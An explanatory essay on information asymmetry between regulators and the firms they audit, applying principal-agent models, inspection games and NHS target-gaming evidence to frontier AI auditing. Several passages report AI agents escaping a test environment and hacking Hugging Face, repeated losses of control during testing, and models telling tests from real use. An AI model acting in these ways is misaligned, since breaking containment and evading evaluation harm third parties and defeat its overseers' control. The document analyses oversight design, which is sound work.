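# Information asymmetry between regulators and the firms they audit: which audit designs reduce it

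## What regulators do not know about the companies they oversee

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a relationship knows relevant facts that the other does not. Nearly all regulation involves it. A company knows its own processes, costs and mistakes firsthand, while the agency that oversees it relies on filings, visits and complaints. Economists call the party that wants something done the principal and the better-informed party that is to do it the agent. In regulation, the government is the principal and the company is the agent, though the terms fit only loosely because the company did not seek the role and may prefer to do as little as possible of what the government wants.

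An audit can narrow the information gap by having an outsider check a company's claims about itself against its private records and report the findings to others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) traces modern financial auditing to the nineteenth century, when foreign investors were financing American railroads, and describes comparable checks in food safety, aviation and consumer goods. It calls for similar checks on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. How much an audit narrows the gap depends on its design, including who picks the auditor and which records the auditor may open.

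### Hidden information and hidden action

A pollution law might cap a factory's smoke and require it to use a filter. The factory's manager knows how dirty its coal is, but the pollution agency's inspector does not. This is hidden information, a fact that the agent (the manager) knows and the principal (the inspector) cannot see. The manager also decides whether to run the filter at three in the morning, when running it costs money and nobody is looking. This is hidden action, which means the principal cannot see how much effort or care the agent takes.

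Both problems have older names from insurance. Hidden action corresponds to moral hazard, as when an insured driver takes less care. Hidden information corresponds to adverse selection, in which the riskiest policyholders gain most from looking like everyone else. Brundage and colleagues expect adverse selection among AI developers because customers cannot tell a developer that pays for safety work from a careless one that can make much the same claims while spending less.

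Regulators need different evidence to check how dirty a plant's coal is than to check whether the plant runs its filter. The coal doesn't change while an inspector has a sample tested in a laboratory, but the plant can switch the filter on when the inspector arrives and off when the inspector leaves. One visit therefore shows very little about whether the filter runs on other nights. To find out, the inspector needs a continuous meter, the electricity bills, or a worker who is willing to talk.

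### What an AI developer knows

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The table sorts what such a company knows and a regulator typically does not. Most of the records in the middle column appear in Brundage and colleagues' list of things an auditor might ask to see.

| What the developer knows | Records that would show it | Kind of asymmetry |
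|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of unreleased models | Copies of the model saved during training; versions with few safeguards | Hidden fact |
| Unpublished test results | Evaluation logs, prompts, scoring rules | Hidden fact; the choice of what to publish is a hidden action |
| Training methods and data | Data summaries, training procedures, records of computing power | Hidden fact |
| Internal deployment (the company's use of its own models) | System logs, monitoring dashboards | Hidden fact as to which systems exist; hidden action as to how staff supervise them |
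| Security practice | Access controls, security reviews, interviews with staff | Mostly hidden action |
| Incidents | Internal incident reports, complaints, letters from outside researchers | Hidden fact; the effort to look for incidents is a hidden action |
| Safety decisions | Board minutes, approval emails, escalation threads | Hidden action |

An episode from July 2026 illustrates several of these rows. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) broke out of a closed test environment at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol together with "an even more capable" unreleased model. Outsiders could not have examined the unreleased model by opening an account.

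Models that a company keeps internal are the hardest for a regulator to examine. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes this as a different kind of problem, because regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. Regulators also have no authority to demand facts such as training compute, capabilities and deployment status until they have established that a statute covers the developer, which depends on those same facts. New York's RAISE Act partly addresses this by requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement that identifies them. California's SB 53 creates no register of developers and leaves the state to find them itself.

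The Hugging Face attack also provides a clear example of hidden action. OpenAI admitted afterwards that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). An evaluator could have run every available test on the model without discovering this, because the omission was in the conduct of the company's staff.

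The number of such episodes is hidden and disputed. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR reports is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. No court has tested these claims, and the state, as plaintiff, has reason to make OpenAI sound evasive. OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the state's figure is right, the state still depended on OpenAI to supply it.

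Some facts are unknown to the company too. OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after others had contained it and the FBI knew about it, according to a Reuters account in Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Until then, an auditor who relied on the company's knowledge would not have learned of the attack either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a developer's own tests could also miss a dangerous capability. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons to distrust self-assessment: the developer's incentives and the limits of its understanding. Only the incentives are a principal-agent problem, so an audit that aligned them perfectly would still not show the developer what it had missed.

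Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable before a model's release. A regulator who obtained every record in the table might still be unable to use them. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) counts computing power and specialised tooling among the sources of asymmetry, alongside the model, its data and its documentation. Without that computing power and tooling, an outsider cannot run many of the analyses that the company runs routinely.

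### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between evaluation, verification and audit, terms that people use loosely. An evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation operating it. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, such as a published figure for the computing power used in training. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate, that it meets the relevant standards, or both. For a frontier AI audit, they also require deep and secure access to non-public information.

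Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, and that it holds back any model that can. Asking the model about pathogens is evaluation. Checking that the announced score matches the test logs, and that the tested model is the one on sale, is verification. An auditor would do both, then ask whether the company followed its own release rule and whether that rule is adequate by the standards of the field. The auditor would see hidden action mainly at this last stage.

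Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025 and found that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist, although they count one or two recent reviews as audits at their lowest level of assurance. Most third-party assessments relied on public information and publicly accessible products. Most evaluators had only black-box access, so they could send inputs to a model and read its outputs but see nothing else. Developers who gave more access typically did so under individually negotiated contracts with confidential terms, and they could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days.

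Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this finding rests partly on their own experience, and several of them work for organisations that would have more to do if developers took their advice. But the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, describes much the same arrangement. It writes in its report on third-party assessments that developers engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results, and that good practice means giving them "only the minimum information necessary". The Forum thus treats as a principle what Brundage and colleagues regard as a weakness. Access has widened since then, through agreements in autumn 2026 that brought evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, though the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

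The field is small, with perhaps a few hundred full-time specialists by the estimate of Brundage and colleagues. Three private organisations and three public bodies matter most here:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do autonomously and reviews developers' own risk reports.
- Apollo Research specialises in tests for deception and scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions.
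- Transluce emphasises white-box evaluation, which examines a model's internal workings as well as its answers.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff, tests models before release and publishes more about its methods than most of its counterparts abroad.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar testing for the American government with substantially fewer resources.
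- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

### The auditor is an agent too

A third-party auditor is a body, separate from both the company and the regulator, that checks the company's claims or conduct. It has a payroll to meet and a reputation to protect, and it knows more about its own work than anyone who reads its report. The regulator may lack information because the company kept it from the auditor, or because the auditor withheld it or did not look very hard.

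When a factory hires a private laboratory to measure its smoke, the manager can schedule the visit for a shift when the factory pollutes less. Even if the laboratory comes during a more polluting shift, it may report less pollution than it measured, because the manager will decide which laboratory to hire next year.

Suppose an audit has an 80% chance of finding any violation that exists, and the auditor reports half of what it finds. The regulator then learns of 40% of the violations at audited firms. Perfect access would raise the chance of detection to 100%, but the regulator would still learn of only half. Formal treatments such as *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) add that even honest results come from finite samples, so the regulator must also allow for sampling error.

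Both gaps exist at AI developers. On the company's side, even METR, which has the deepest access Anthropic grants, may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On the auditor's side, Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure on evaluators to soften what they say about one model because they need the developer's cooperation to see the next. Evaluators can also have ordinary commercial interests. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide.

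An auditor may also know something it is not allowed to disclose. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Telling readers that something is missing is much better than leaving them unaware of it, but they still would not know what the missing information was.

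### The case for confidentiality

There are good reasons not to publish everything, even though doing so would close both gaps. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, are very valuable to rivals, as are the methods behind them. An auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another. Each additional person with access to the weights also increases the risk of theft or sabotage. A precise account of how a safeguard works helps anyone who wants to break it, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how they think a model could be used to make chemical or biological weapons. Privacy law and export controls restrict some disclosures even when the company is willing to make them. Test questions also need protection, because a developer can train a model on published questions, and its score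 then means little.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it keeps some of its safety work private because malicious actors might use it and because facts about computing power and training are commercially sensitive. The sensitive facts are often the ones an auditor needs. A competitor could learn from a ledger of computing power how large the next model will be, for instance, and an auditor could learn from it whether there was an undisclosed training run. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions.

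Brundage and colleagues judge that developers' reasons for secrecy fall far short of explaining the current gaps in reporting. Those reasons are strong for withholding model weights and details of how safeguards work, but much weaker for withholding who approved a release and on what evidence. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) therefore proposes that laboratories publish a register of their safety decisions, which would show how they govern themselves while revealing little to competitors about what their models can do.

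A reason to withhold information from the public does not automatically justify withholding it from an auditor. Companies routinely show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired security testers under controlled terms. An auditor who has read the full text can also tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable, as METR has done after reading an unredacted safety document.

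## How a company can look compliant while doing less

Outsiders cannot easily tell a company that keeps its records closed for good reasons from one that does so to hide neglect. A company shirks when it does less than a duty requires but still benefits from appearing to fulfil it. The factory in the earlier example shirks if it buys the filter, shows it to the inspector and switches it off at night.

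Since the 1970s, economists have modelled when firms gain by shirking and how much checking it takes to stop them. The models are heavily simplified, but working through small numerical examples gives results that few people would guess. In one model, a regulator can double a fine without reducing violations.

### Judging effort from imperfect signs

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) presents a standard model of hidden action. An agent chooses how much effort, *a*, to make, and would prefer to make less if the reward were the same. The outcome, *x*, depends partly on effort and partly on luck. The principal sees *x* but not *a*, so the reward can depend only on *x*, and the agent chooses the effort that suits it best under that reward.

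Holmstrom assumes the agent dislikes risk. An agent who didn't mind risk could take on the whole outcome and would then have every reason to work. Paying a risk-averse agent by outcome motivates work but also exposes the agent to luck, while a flat payment removes both the risk and the reason to work. The best contract is a compromise, and it always falls short of what the two sides could achieve if effort were visible. In Holmstrom's example, the agent is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs on average. With the numbers Holmstrom chooses, the repairman works at level 1 for a flat wage if the principal can see his effort, but the best contract gets half that effort if the principal sees only how long the machine ran.

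That contract adjusts pay according to the ratio *f*ₐ(*x*,*a*) / *f*(*x*,*a*), where *f*(*x*,*a*) is the probability of outcome *x* when effort is *a*, and *f*ₐ(*x*,*a*) is the change in that probability if the agent works slightly harder. It pays a bonus for outcomes that extra effort makes more likely and imposes a penalty for those it makes less likely.

The principal may also see a second signal, *y*. Holmstrom calls *y* uninformative if the joint probability of the two signals splits into *g*(*x*,*y*) × *h*(*x*,*a*), so that effort appears only in the factor without *y*. In that case, *x* already contains all the information about effort that *y* could provide. Otherwise *y* is informative, and Holmstrom proves that a contract can use it to make both parties better off, however noisy it is.

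A pollution agency might check whether a factory runs its filter by reading a soot meter in a nearby town. A clean reading could mean that the filter ran or that the wind carried the smoke away. The factory's electricity bill helps distinguish the two because the filter uses power. Wind records also help, even though the factory doesn't control the wind, because a clean reading on a still night is much better evidence of a working filter than one in a gale. A second printout of the same soot reading adds nothing. An auditor therefore has reason to ask for records that prove nothing on their own but help interpret the others.

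The result assumes that the signal costs nothing to obtain, and it does not measure how much the signal is worth, which may be very little. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes the principle as widely believed to be the most robust result in the moral hazard literature, with substantial influence on regulation. But Holmstrom's proof requires the agent to have a single best level of effort under the contract, and he concedes that this is very difficult to verify outside specific problems. A company also does not bargain with its regulator as an employee does with an employer, so it may well prefer that the regulator see less. The logic of inference still applies to regulation, since better signals let a regulator punish bad luck less often and neglect more often.

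### When the regulator measures only part of the duty

Companies have many duties, and regulators can measure some of them much better than others. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. If two tasks compete for the same hours, a strong reward for one means the worker gives up more by spending an hour on the other. When the employer cannot measure the second task, a weaker reward for the first may get better work overall.

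Suppose a safety team has ten days to divide between a standard test, whose score the regulator sees, and a search for unfamiliar failures, which the regulator cannot see. Each task is of little use without the other, so let the public benefit be the number of days spent on one multiplied by the number spent on the other. Without a bonus, the team spends five days on each, for a benefit of 25. With a bonus tied to the test, it spends eight days on the test and two on the search. The effort the regulator can measure rises by 60%, but the benefit falls to 16.

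The team in this example has done real work on the test. Gaming goes further by improving the result without improving what the test is meant to measure, as when a developer trains a model on the test questions. Both produce a better score, and a regulator who sees only the score cannot tell either one from an all-round improvement.

This is consistent with the finding that any informative signal has value. A principal can always give a new measure little weight, so the measure does harm only when the principal attaches strong rewards to it and nothing protects the unmeasured work. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmstrom describes moving from models "narrowly focused on pay for performance" to ones in which employees handle several tasks and firms rely heavily on instruments other than money.

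### The price of hidden information

A company also starts out knowing things the regulator doesn't, such as its own costs. In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), Baron and Myerson study a regulator that sets a monopoly's price and subsidy but has to rely on the company's own report of its costs. A company with low costs will claim high ones if that earns it a higher price. Baron and Myerson work out prices and subsidies that leave the company no reason to misreport.

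*Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) includes a model of a regulated company with two possible costs. For example, suppose each unit costs the company either $4 or $6 to make, with equal probability, and customers buy 20 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars. A regulator who knew the cost would set the price equal to it and cover the company's fixed costs separately. If the regulator relies on the company's report instead, a $4 company can report $6, sell 14 units and keep $2 on each, for a gain of $28. To get an honest report, the regulator has to let the low-cost company earn that $28 anyway. Economists call this gain an information rent.

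The regulator can reduce the rent by making the high-cost option less attractive. In Armstrong and Sappington's version, the best price for a company that reports high costs is

*p*ₕ = *c*ₕ + [φ / (1 − φ)] × (1 − α) × (*c*ₕ − *c*ₗ),

where *c*ₕ and *c*ₗ are the high and low costs, φ is the probability that costs are low, and α is the weight the regulator gives to the company's profit compared with customers' benefit. A regulator who cares only about customers sets α to zero, which gives a price of $8. The regulator also charges a fee that takes back the extra profit a true high-cost company would make at that price. Only 12 units now sell, so a lying $4 company gains $24 instead of $28. Customers are $4 better off when costs are low and $2 worse off when they are high.

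Safety rules can create the same kind of rent. If an agency grants a looser smoke limit to plants that claim high costs, a plant that could clean up cheaply has a reason to claim them too, because it keeps the savings. If the agency refuses leniency to everyone, it might force plants whose costs really are high to close.

Audits reduce the rent, which is the extra profit a company earns because it knows its costs better than the regulator does. In the model in *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984), the regulator can pay to observe the company's actual costs after setting the price. It audits when the company reports high costs, and orders a refund to consumers if actual costs are lower than the report implied. It doesn't audit reports of low costs, because the company gains nothing by understating its costs.

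The audit does not have to be very accurate. In the earlier example, companies that report $6 receive a price of $6. If the regulator audits each of them with a method that is right three times in four, it can fine the company $42 when the audit points to low costs and pay it $14 when the audit points to high costs. An honest high-cost company then breaks even on the audit on average, while a lying low-cost company loses an average of $28, which cancels its gain from lying. Armstrong and Sappington show that any informative audit can remove the whole rent this way if there is no limit on fines and the company does not mind risk.

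Those conditions are hard to meet. In the example, one honest company in four has to pay a $42 fine, which few legal systems would accept. If the law capped the fine at $21 and the bonus were cut to $7 to match, a liar would lose only $14 on average and keep half of the rent.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asks which reports are worth checking. An investor finances a project, and only the entrepreneur sees what it earns unless the two sides pay to verify it. Under a fixed rule for when to check, Townsend finds that the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The entrepreneur pays a set amount and nobody checks, unless the entrepreneur reports earning too little to pay.

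Checking at random can be cheaper still. Suppose the project earns either 100 or 20, and the entrepreneur owes 40 after a good year and everything after a bad one. In a good year, an honest entrepreneur keeps 60. One who falsely reports a bad year pays 20 and keeps 80, but loses everything if the report is verified. If π is the chance that a bad report is verified, an entrepreneur who cares only about the average payoff stays honest as long as (1 − π) × 80 is no more than 60. Verifying a quarter of the bad reports is therefore enough.

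The lesson for regulators is to concentrate on claims that lighten a company's duties, such as a developer's statement that its new model falls below a danger threshold. However, Townsend's model assumes that verification never errs. He also notes that it contains no independent auditors, so it doesn't cover the risk that an auditor goes easy on a client.

### A game between company and inspector

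In Baron and Besanko's model, the regulator announces in advance when it will audit and keeps to that policy. It may be tempted to skip the audits, because if the policy works, companies report honestly and each audit finds nothing, so it looks like a waste of money. In an inspection game, the regulator makes no such promise. It is free to choose whether to audit, and the company is free to choose whether to comply.

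Suppose that shirking saves a company *c* = 10. The regulator audits with probability *p*, and an audit detects shirking with probability *d* = 0.5. A company caught shirking pays a fine of *F* = 50. An audit costs the regulator *k* = 1, and a detection is worth *B* = 10 to it. The table shows the average result of each combination.

| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
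| **Company complies** | Company −10, regulator −1 | Company −10, regulator 0 |
| **Company shirks** | Company −25, regulator +4 | Company 0, regulator 0 |

No combination in the table is stable. If the regulator never audits, companies shirk, which makes auditing worthwhile. If the regulator then audits everyone, companies comply and auditing is no longer worthwhile. The game settles only when the regulator audits some of the time and companies comply some of the time, at rates that leave neither side with anything to gain by changing.

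A company complies if the expected fine is at least as large as the saving, or *p* × *d* × *F* ≥ *c*. These are equal when *p* = 10 / (0.5 × 50) = 0.4. The regulator finds an audit worthwhile if *v* × *d* × *B* ≥ *k*, where *v* is the violation rate, and breaks even when *v* = 1 / (0.5 × 10) = 0.2. In equilibrium, the regulator audits 40% of companies, and 20% of companies shirk.

The general formulas are *p* = *c* / (*d* × *F*) and *v* = *k* / (*d* × *B*). In the next table, one number changes at a time.

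| Change | Audit rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Fine rises from 50 to 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Detection probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Audit cost rises from 1 to 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Value of a detection rises from 10 to 20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The larger fine deters companies at first. But as they start to comply, auditing becomes less worthwhile, so the regulator cuts back until shirking is as attractive as before. Violations then return to their earlier level, with half as many audits. Tsebelis (1990) found the same for police and criminals. Under a wide variety of conditions, a harsher penalty does not change criminal behaviour at equilibrium. His *Penalty and Crime* (1993) reports the same result from two further models, in which harsher penalties changed police behaviour instead.

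Better detection works differently because it makes each audit more productive, so the regulator is willing to keep auditing even when fewer companies shirk. This can make the regulator look less effective to anyone who judges it by the number of violators it catches. With the starting values, 200 of 1,000 companies violate the rules and the regulator catches 40. With a detection probability of 0.8, 125 companies violate them and it catches 25.

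The result about fines depends on the setup. With *d* = 0.5 and a fine below 20, every company would shirk even if it were certain to be audited, so raising the fine past 20 would sharply reduce violations. The fine may also affect the regulator's payoff. If the agency kept the money it collected, a larger fine would make each detection more valuable to it and so reduce violations. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) makes a related criticism, calling Tsebelis's result misleading because the payoffs are not independent of one another, and gives tax evasion as a case where this matters.

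Raising the fine does increase compliance if the regulator can commit to an audit rate. Suppose a statute requires it to audit 30% of companies every year, whatever it expects to find. With a fine of 50, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.5 × 50 = 7.5, so companies shirk. With a fine of 70, it is 10.5, so they comply. The regulator can't respond to the larger fine by auditing less, so only the companies change their behavior.

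Game theorists call announcing inspection procedures in advance "inspector leadership". *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats it as a natural part of the theory. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) finds that it leads to legal behaviour under reasonable assumptions, even when false alarms can occur. The inspector can announce the procedure without announcing whom it will visit, so a company knows the odds of an inspection but not whether it will be inspected.

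Keeping such a commitment is politically awkward. At the starting values, a regulator that audited slightly more than 400 of its 1,000 companies would deter all of them, so it would spend a little over 400 on audits and find no violations. A legislature looking for savings could easily conclude that the audits were unnecessary, and cutting them would bring the violations back.

### What a pass is worth

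Customers and the public seldom see an audit rate, only that a company passed. Suppose that 70% of companies comply and that the auditor passes all of them, along with 80% of violators. Out of 100 companies, 70 compliant ones and 24 violators pass, so the probability that a company that passed is compliant is 70 / 94, or 74%. Before the audit the probability was already 70%, so the public has learned almost nothing from it. If only 20% of violators pass, the probability is 70 / 76, or 92%.

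If a share *q* of companies comply and all of them pass the audit, but a share *m* of violators also pass, the probability that a passing company complies is *q* / [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *m*]. A pass is therefore less reliable evidence of compliance when fewer companies comply.

| Companies that comply | Meaning of a pass if 80% of violators pass | Meaning of a pass if 20% of violators pass |
|---|---|---|
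| 30% | 35% | 68% |
| 70% | 74% | 92% |
| 95% | 96% | 99% |

If most companies in an industry shirk, passing even a strict audit leaves considerable doubt about whether a company complies. A weak audit can look accurate in an industry where nearly all comply, because almost every company it passes deserved to pass. A good record of passes is therefore poor evidence that an auditor catches violators. Regulators can get better evidence by testing the auditor on cases where someone else already knows whether the company complied, and counting how many violators pass.

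The share of violators who pass depends on the auditor's honesty as well as its skill. The auditor from the previous section finds 80% of violations but reports only half of those, so 60% of violators pass. If 70% of companies comply, a company that passes has an 80% chance of being compliant. That chance would rise to 92% if the auditor reported every violation it found. Whoever chooses and pays the auditor can influence how much it reports.

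Better detection makes a passed audit stronger evidence of compliance, because fewer companies shirk and the auditor catches a larger share of those that do. In the inspection game with a detection probability of *d* = 0.5, 20% of companies shirk and half of those pass the audit, so a company that passes has an 89% chance of being compliant. With *d* = 0.8, the chance is 97%.

### Compliance on paper

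In these models, companies calculate, but sociologists have described how the same outcome can arise without anyone planning a deception. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in a 1977 article, *Institutionalized Organizations*, that organisations adopt formal structures partly because society expects them. A hospital or school gains legitimacy by having the expected departments, job titles and written procedures, whether or not these improve its work. The structure often fits the daily work badly, so the organisation keeps the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, and everyone assumes in good faith that the procedures are working. They also observed that such organisations tend to avoid close inspection, which would expose the mismatch.

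In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power extended the argument to audits. He studied the rapid spread of auditing in Britain during the 1980s and 1990s and found that auditors often examined an organisation's control systems more closely than its work. Organisations responded by producing records that auditors could check. Some had a special unit deal with the auditors while everyone else carried on as before. In others, audits changed the work, which could be just as damaging if staff came to value what they could document over what was useful.

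Decoupling can defeat an audit even when the auditor is honest and follows the procedure carefully. An auditor who checks only whether a factory has a filter policy, a trained filter officer and a signed maintenance log will pass every factory that has them. If nearly all violators keep good paperwork, nearly all of them pass, and in the example above, the probability that a passing factory is compliant stays close to the original 70%.

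The organisational account also calls for a different remedy. A larger fine works on managers who know they are shirking, but those who sincerely believe in their paperwork see no reason to change. The auditor therefore has to compare documents with practice, for instance by visiting at night or asking the operators what they did last Tuesday. At an AI developer that requires staff to monitor agents during testing, the auditor would check this written rule against the monitoring logs for a sample of tests. OpenAI has admitted to gaps in this kind of monitoring, but its admission does not show whether the cause was calculation, decoupling or an oversight.

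### Where the assumptions fail

In the condition *p* × *d* × *F* ≥ *c*, the fine is a known number. Managers deciding this year's safety budget may have to guess whether a court would uphold a fine and how large it would be. If they think a fine of 50 has an even chance of surviving an appeal, it deters them no more than a guaranteed fine of 25, and the audit rate needed for compliance doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Deterrence also stops growing once a fine exceeds what the company can pay. Until California's case against OpenAI is decided, other developers cannot use it to estimate their own exposure. In other industries, laws often set fines well below the levels implied by the models.

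The inspection game also assumes that everyone can tell a violation from compliance. Under a vague standard, an auditor will sometimes fault a company that complied. If this happens with probability *e*, complying no longer fully protects a company, and the condition becomes *p* × (*d* − *e*) × *F* ≥ *c*. With *d* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.1, the required audit rate rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If the standard is so vague that the auditor faults compliant and noncompliant companies equally often, *d* equals *e*, and no fine or audit rate gives a company a reason to comply.

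Some of an AI developer's duties are easy to check and others are hard. Anyone can check whether a company filed a safety report by the deadline, but Bengio and colleagues found that it is much harder to tell whether the report judged risk soundly. Regulators will therefore tend to enforce the deadline more strictly than the quality of the judgement. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning suggests that companies will then put their effort into punctual, well-formatted reports.

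In Baron and Myerson's model, the monopoly knows its own costs exactly. Armstrong and Sappington point out that this kind of analysis also assumes the regulator understands the structure of the industry and exactly how its own knowledge is limited. In the example above, the regulator did not know whether the company's cost was $4 or $6, but it knew that these were the only possibilities and that they were equally likely. Nobody has comparable probabilities for the dangers of a new kind of AI model.

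A reporting scheme can at best reveal what the company knows, so rewards for truthful reporting would not have revealed the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI noticed it. Such rewards could even discourage companies from looking for defects. Suppose the law fines a company for hiding a known defect but not for failing to discover one. A company that never tests its filter can then truthfully say that it knows of no problem, and it avoids having to report a fault and pay for repairs, as it would if it tested the filter and found it broken. The regulator can remove this advantage by requiring specified tests and monitoring, with records that an auditor can inspect, so that not knowing about a defect excuses a company only if it has looked for one.

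## How public services gamed their targets, and when targets worked

Records help an auditor only if they are accurate, and the company under audit usually writes them. Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from public services. Governments have judged hospitals, schools, clinics and city officials by figures that those being judged could influence, and researchers have sometimes compared those figures with a separate measurement.

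### Meeting targets in the English health service

In 2001, the government began publishing star ratings for the trusts that run hospitals and ambulance services in England's National Health Service (NHS). Each trust received zero to three stars for its results on about 50 kinds of target, a few of them "key" targets. Managers with poor results risked public embarrassment and losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet production planning.

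According to official figures, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Official figures also show that in March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission. The share who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

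From 1996, ambulance trusts had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only about 40%. It became a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year the worst trust reported nearly 70%.

The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected the ambulance trusts, then examined the distribution of individual response times. Normally, the number of responses falls unevenly from minute to minute. Some trusts instead had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggested that staff had recorded responses of eight to nine minutes as under eight. The commission found evidence that a third of the trusts had "corrected" their times.

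A few altered records can decide whether a trust passes. For example, a trust that reaches 710 of 1,000 urgent calls within eight minutes, and another 60 within the following minute, would miss the target with 71%. If staff changed the recorded times for 40 of those 60 calls to under eight minutes, the trust would pass with 75% without any ambulance arriving sooner.

Trusts could also improve their results without altering recorded times. They had to decide which calls were life-threatening, and the share they classified this way ranged from under 10% to over 50%. They also started the clock at different points. Some trusts allegedly moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns, which would let them reach more patients within eight minutes but leave rural patients waiting longer.

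Some hospitals also made patients wait in ambulances outside A&E until staff were confident of meeting the target of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds to meet a target of finding emergency patients a bed within 12 hours of admission. The National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In some cases junior staff had followed incorrect procedures, while other cases looked like deliberate manipulation.

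The worst documented harm came from one major hospital's eye department. It met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. The hospital's incident forms recorded 25 patients who lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. The figures for new patients may have been accurate, but the hospital had moved effort from an unmeasured task to a measured one, as the multi-task model from the previous section predicts.

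### How much of the improvement was real

These cases do not show how common gaming was. Bevan and Hood acknowledge that most of the evidence came haphazardly from inquiries and anecdotes, because nobody systematically audited the data behind the ratings. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their results.

In *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) compared the change in waiting times in England with the change in Scotland, which had the same kind of health service but did not adopt the target regime. If the share of long waits fell by ten percentage points in England and by two in Scotland, for example, this method would attribute eight points of England's fall to the targets. It assumes that waiting times in the two countries would have followed the same trend without the targets.

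Propper and colleagues found that the regime reduced the proportion of patients waiting more than six, nine and twelve months. The comparison varied depending on whether they used published or unpublished data, but both pointed to a reduction. Hospitals could still have produced part of it by altering their waiting lists, since they supplied much of the data the government used to judge them.

Critics had predicted that the four-hour A&E target would lead to gaming and to effort substitution, in which staff neglect whatever the target leaves out. Kelman and Friedman (2009) tested for both in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, using data from all 155 hospital trusts in England. They found dramatic improvements between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of either problem.

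This is strong evidence against the view that the target did more harm than good in a typical A&E department. It does not contradict the reports of ambulances queuing outside particular hospitals, because a few serious abuses can go undetected in a comparison across 155 trusts. It also does not cover the ambulance services, where the evidence of altered times was strongest.

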